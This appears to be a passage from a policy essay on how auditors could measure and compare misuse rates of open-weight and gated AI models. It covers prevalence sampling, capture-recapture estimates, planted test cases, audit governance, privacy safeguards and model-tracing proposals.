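Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of misuse, wrongly label 1 in 10,000 innocent conversations as misuse, and measure a rate of 1.9 in 10,000. The corrected rate is 1 in 10,000. But if they mislabel 1.5 in 10,000 innocent conversations, the corrected rate is about 0.44 in 10,000. Such small error rates are hard to measure, so it is safer to have a second reviewer independently check every apparent case of misuse. Reviewers cannot classify some conversations, such as a request that could come from either a burglar or a locksmith. The auditor should report those separately and give the misuse rate with and without them.

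### What social media companies already do

Social media companies have published prevalence figures for years. Meta estimates the share of views on Facebook and Instagram that go to content breaking a given rule. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07 to 0.08 percent of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content made up 0.20 to 0.21 percent.

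Older figures show why this is better than counting removals. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), Facebook acted on 17.4 million pieces of hate speech and 8.2 million pieces of bullying and harassment in the last quarter of 2021. Yet bullying and harassment accounted for more views, at 0.11 to 0.12 percent, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 percent for hate speech. Facebook found 96 percent of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it, but only 59 percent of the bullying, so unequal detection probably explains part of the difference between the two measures.

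Wei and colleagues found a similar reversal when they sampled comments on Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community. Moderators of the legal advice community removed 7.65 percent of comments, ten times the share in the politics community. Yet personal attacks made up only 1.5 percent of the comments still visible in the legal advice community, compared with 7 percent in politics. Combining the two kinds of data gives an estimate of detection:

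share of violations removed = violations removed ÷ (violations removed + violations still visible)

This came to 84 percent for legal advice and 10 percent for politics. Both are upper limits, because Wei and colleagues had to assume that every removed comment was a personal attack, and the legal advice moderators also remove off-topic comments. An auditor of AI services could make the same calculation with bans and a prevalence sample, without that assumption.

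Outsiders have checked Meta's figures twice. In 2019, an advisory group led by two Yale professors judged prevalence a reasonable measure, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). The group's members were paid but weren't Facebook employees (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2019). The accounting firm EY then audited the figures for late 2021. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* states that EY had full access to the data it needed and could speak to dozens of employees.

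EY concluded that Meta had calculated the figures fairly and had effective controls over the process. It gave no opinion on whether reviewers had labeled the content correctly, or on Meta's description of its sampling method. Meta has at least two people label each sampled item, with a third to break ties. But a comparison of AI misuse is most likely to go wrong in the labeling, which an audit limited to the arithmetic would not check.

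A change in labeling can look like a change in behavior. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better training and procedures for reviewers. Meta also said it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, so later changes may partly reflect the new method. If two AI companies used separate review teams, their measured misuse rates could easily differ by this much even if their users behaved identically. This is a strong reason to have one team label all the conversations.

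Integrity Institute's *Metrics and Transparency Summary* calls prevalence figures inadequate because they don't show the scale of the harm across society or why people encountered it. Publishing total views as well, or total conversations for an AI service, would fix the problem of scale.

AI companies have already measured similarly rare events. Futurism reports that OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ways it might undermine users' judgment, and found that fewer than 1 in 1,000 had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. Neither study measured misuse, but Anthropic's sample was larger than the 960,000 conversations that a simple misuse study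 would need, so sample size isn't a serious obstacle.

### Starting from victims

For private copies of a model, the study has to start from the harm. Researchers gather cases from victims, hotlines and websites, or, for hacking, from the companies that respond to break-ins. They then try to trace the tool used in each case. The sample should include cases involving gated models, because open-weight cases alone wouldn't allow a comparison.

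Tracing is slow, so it makes sense to investigate a few hundred randomly chosen cases thoroughly rather than thousands superficially. Investigators can look at metadata, ask websites for account records or, in criminal cases, examine the suspect's computer. If they identify the channel in 70 percent of 500 random cases, the bounds that allow for unattributed cases are 30 percentage points apart, and sampling error adds a few points. Choosing the cases that look easiest to trace would lower the unattributed share, but the sample would no longer represent all the cases.

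The sources of cases are also selective. People report to a hotline only if they know it exists, and companies hire an incident responder only if they can afford one. Asking a random sample of people whether anyone has made such an image of them avoids this problem, but misses victims who never found out. A survey can also supply the missing denominator. If 1 percent of adults run an image model on their own computer, a survey of 10,000 adults would measure that share to within about 0.2 percentage points, assuming people answer honestly.

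Researchers can then use each part of the study to check the other. Suppose prevalence sampling shows that 10,000 people made such images through gated services, and victims' reports lead investigators to 200 of them, or about 2 percent. If reports also lead to 300 people who used private copies, and those offenders are equally likely to be found, there are about 15,000 of them in total. If they are only half as likely to be found, there are about 30,000. The assumed likelihood of detection matters because someone careful enough to run a private model may also be careful about sharing the images. The researchers should therefore apply the break-even rule and publish the result for a range of detection ratios.

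### Estimating the missing cases from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many cases nobody recorded. Ecologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, tag them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch has tags.

For fake images, a hotline and the police could each keep a list of cases. Suppose the hotline has 400 cases, the police have 300, and 60 appear on both lists. The hotline's list therefore includes 60 of the 300 police cases, or 20 percent. If it also includes 20 percent of all cases, the total is 400 ÷ 0.2, or 2,000. In general:

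estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B ÷ cases on both

The two lists together contain 640 different cases, so about 1,360 are on neither, and the overall detection probability is 32 percent. The 95 percent range for the total is roughly 1,600 to 2,400, accounting only for chance.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. This often isn't true. Suppose that 40 of the 60 shared cases are on the police list only because the hotline passed them on. Without those referrals, the police would have found 260 cases, 20 of them also on the hotline's list. The estimated total is then 400 × 260 ÷ 20, or 5,200, more than two and a half times the original estimate.

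If being on the first list makes a case *k* times as likely as the average case to be on the second, the estimate is too low by a factor of *k*:

estimated total = true total ÷ *k*

In this example, *k* is 2.6. It can exceed 1 without any contact between the two organizations, because some cases are more conspicuous than others. A widely shared fake image of a local politician is likely to reach both lists, but one that stays on its maker's phone will reach neither. If there were another 3,000 cases with no chance of discovery, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 2,000.

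The formula can also give a total that is far too high when the lists cover different groups. A hotline for children and one for adults may together find nearly every case but share almost none. Poor matching also inflates the estimate. If the researchers recognize only half of the 60 shared cases, they will estimate 4,000. A third list helps because researchers can use it to check whether two of the lists overlap more than they would by chance, but adding lists cannot reveal cases that every list misses.

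To compare the two channels, the researchers would estimate misuse in each separately. If *k* were the same for both, the errors would cancel in the ratio, even though both totals were wrong. But *k* may differ. If gated providers pass cases to the police and nobody does so for private copies of open models, *k* will be higher for gated models, and the method will underestimate gated misuse relative to open misuse.

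### Testing detection with planted cases

Auditors can measure detection more directly by creating test cases and counting how many are detected. On a gated service, an auditor could open ordinary accounts and hold conversations that resemble misuse but don't seek anything dangerous. A few people at the company would have to know about the test so that nobody reports the auditor to the police, but the monitoring team would not be told. If the company flags 60 of 200 test cases, its estimated detection rate for such cases is 30 percent, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

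That figure applies to the test cases, which may be easier or harder to detect than real misuse. An experienced criminal knows tricks an auditor may not think of, and someone who misuses a service for months gives the company more chances to notice than a single planted conversation. The test cases should therefore vary in skill and length, and the auditor should publish the result for each type. The auditor also has to remove the test cases from the company's misuse count.

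This approach doesn't work for private copies, because there is no monitoring team to test. But planted cases can test the investigators who trace images to the tools that made them. An auditor could give them harmless images from both open and gated models and record how often they name the right model. Suppose they identify 80 percent of the gated images and 40 percent of the open ones, and never mistake one kind for the other. If they later trace 80 real cases to gated models and 40 to open models, the best estimate is that there were 100 of each.

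A company can use the same method to test the people who label conversations, by slipping examples with known answers into their queue. Nobody can lawfully make CSAM for a test, but a company can test its scanner by adding the digital fingerprint of a harmless picture to the list of known files.

### Who would run it, and who would read the chats

No single organization would be an ideal auditor. An accounting firm can check calculations but knows little about malware. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute has the technical skills, but its government may also want to promote the country's AI industry. A university team supervised by people from both the open and gated camps would probably be the most credible, particularly if both camps approved the analysis plan before seeing any results. A common fund could pay for the audit, so that no provider hires its own auditor.

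The auditor, not the provider, has to choose the conversations. To prevent substitutions, the provider can first make a numbered list of every conversation in the period and publish a digital fingerprint of it. The auditor then draws random numbers to select conversations from the list. If the provider alters the list afterward, the fingerprint will no longer match. This doesn't prove that the original list was complete, so the auditor should also compare it with billing records. Some customers pay for the provider to keep no logs, and the auditor should report how much of the service's use this leaves out.

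The auditor can run the analysis on the provider's computers and take away only totals, so the logs never have to leave the provider. AI can do most of the reading, as in the study by Sharma and colleagues, which used a tool that summarizes and groups conversations so that researchers don't need to see the originals. Pinterest also has an AI model label its samples and asks people to check a random subset. It uses the labels only for measurement, never to punish users. An AI misuse study should adopt the same rule, with an exception agreed in advance for threats to someone's life.

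A study in which no one read the chats would be less reliable. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which looks for signs of psychological risk in conversations, proposes analyzing only the AI's responses and testing the detector on artificial and public conversations instead of private ones. But it cautions that a detector's estimated probabilities may not hold for real traffic. Analyzing only the responses would also miss most of the evidence of intent to misuse a model, which is in the user's messages. OpenAI tested whether about 100,000 public conversations could stand in for its private logs, and noted that older conversations may not produce the same failures, or the same failure rates, as current use. A reasonable compromise is for a small team of vetted reviewers to read the apparent cases of misuse and a random sample of the rest, with names and other personal details removed.

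Even totals and summaries can expose people. *CanaryBench* (2026) tested summaries of groups of conversations and warns that they can leak identifying text, such as an email address next to a medical topic. For published statistics, it suggests differential privacy, which adds a small amount of random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. The noise would barely affect a count of 10,000 cases. OpenAI already publishes privacy-protected totals on how people use ChatGPT through OpenAI Signals.

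The final report should include the code, the definition reviewers used, the number of conversations sampled and every exclusion. It should give bounds for unattributed and unclear cases as well as margins of error. Dobi and colleagues published their formulas and a simulation with artificial data, so outsiders can check Pinterest's method, but Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence levels confidential. A comparison of AI providers would have to make the actual rates public. It would also help to have two teams calculate them separately, much as Meta's *CSER 02 Assessment Scope* (2022) describes computing each figure at least twice with independent code.

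### Proposals for tracking open-weight models

Several existing proposals would make parts of this study easier, though none of them would measure how often people misuse private copies.

Casper and colleagues review three technical approaches, including watermarks, which are hidden signals in a model or its output. A watermark that survived changes to the model would let investigators trace a fake image or a phishing email back to it. Currently, common changes such as compressing a model, training it further or merging it with another can make watermarks undetectable. People who modify models for misuse make these same changes, so the cases investigators could still trace would overrepresent unmodified models.

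Heritage inference compares the weights of two models to work out whether one came from the other. It could help police identify a model on a seized computer, or researchers count a model's descendants on a public site. But it needs the weights, which a victim of fraud doesn't have. Mapping a site the size of Hugging Face would also take millions of comparisons, and current methods struggle with models that have several parents. The remaining approach, proof of training, uses cryptography to show how a developer trained a model, for example that the training data excluded certain harmful material. This may be useful for safety, but it doesn't show what people later do with the model.

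Developers may not be using any of these methods. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tools for tracking a model's origins or spread in the documentation for 16 prominent open-weight models, including ten of the most downloaded and six for images or video. Developers could be using such tools without mentioning them, but outside investigators can't look for a watermark they don't know about.

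Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals, but acknowledge that these won't close the gap in what developers can see. One is to infer how people misuse open models from abuse of similar models behind gated APIs. This may reveal new types of misuse, but it can't be used to compare rates, because it assumes that people misuse both kinds of model in similar ways, which is what the comparison is meant to test. Another is to monitor modified versions of open models on public sites, which measures supply rather than use.

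Their most useful suggestion for this purpose is a shared system for early warnings and incident response. If hotlines, security firms and hosts recorded cases in the same format, including the evidence for which model the offender used, researchers would have both a source of victims' cases and the lists they need for capture-recapture. The system would have to record who told whom about each case, because sharing cases makes the lists less independent.

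The NTIA wants the government to monitor early warning signs. The government could use these signs to decide when to pay for a study of misuse, but they can't replace such a study.

### A checklist for published comparisons

Few published figures come close to this design, but a reader can still judge how much weight one deserves by asking:

- Do all the cases involve the same harm, under a definition that applies equally to every channel?
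- Does "open" mean private copies, hosted models or both, and does "gated" include apps?
- Do the denominator and the cases cover the same people, products and months?
- Who looked for the cases, and could they look equally hard in each channel?
- How many of the cases did someone verify, and how many are only flags, bans or mentions?
- In what share of cases is the channel unknown, and would the ranking survive if all of those belonged to one side?
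- How much likelier would detection have to be in one channel to reverse the ranking?
- Did the researchers choose the comparison before they saw the data, and have they published all the comparisons they made?
- Could someone with no stake in the answer repeat the work?
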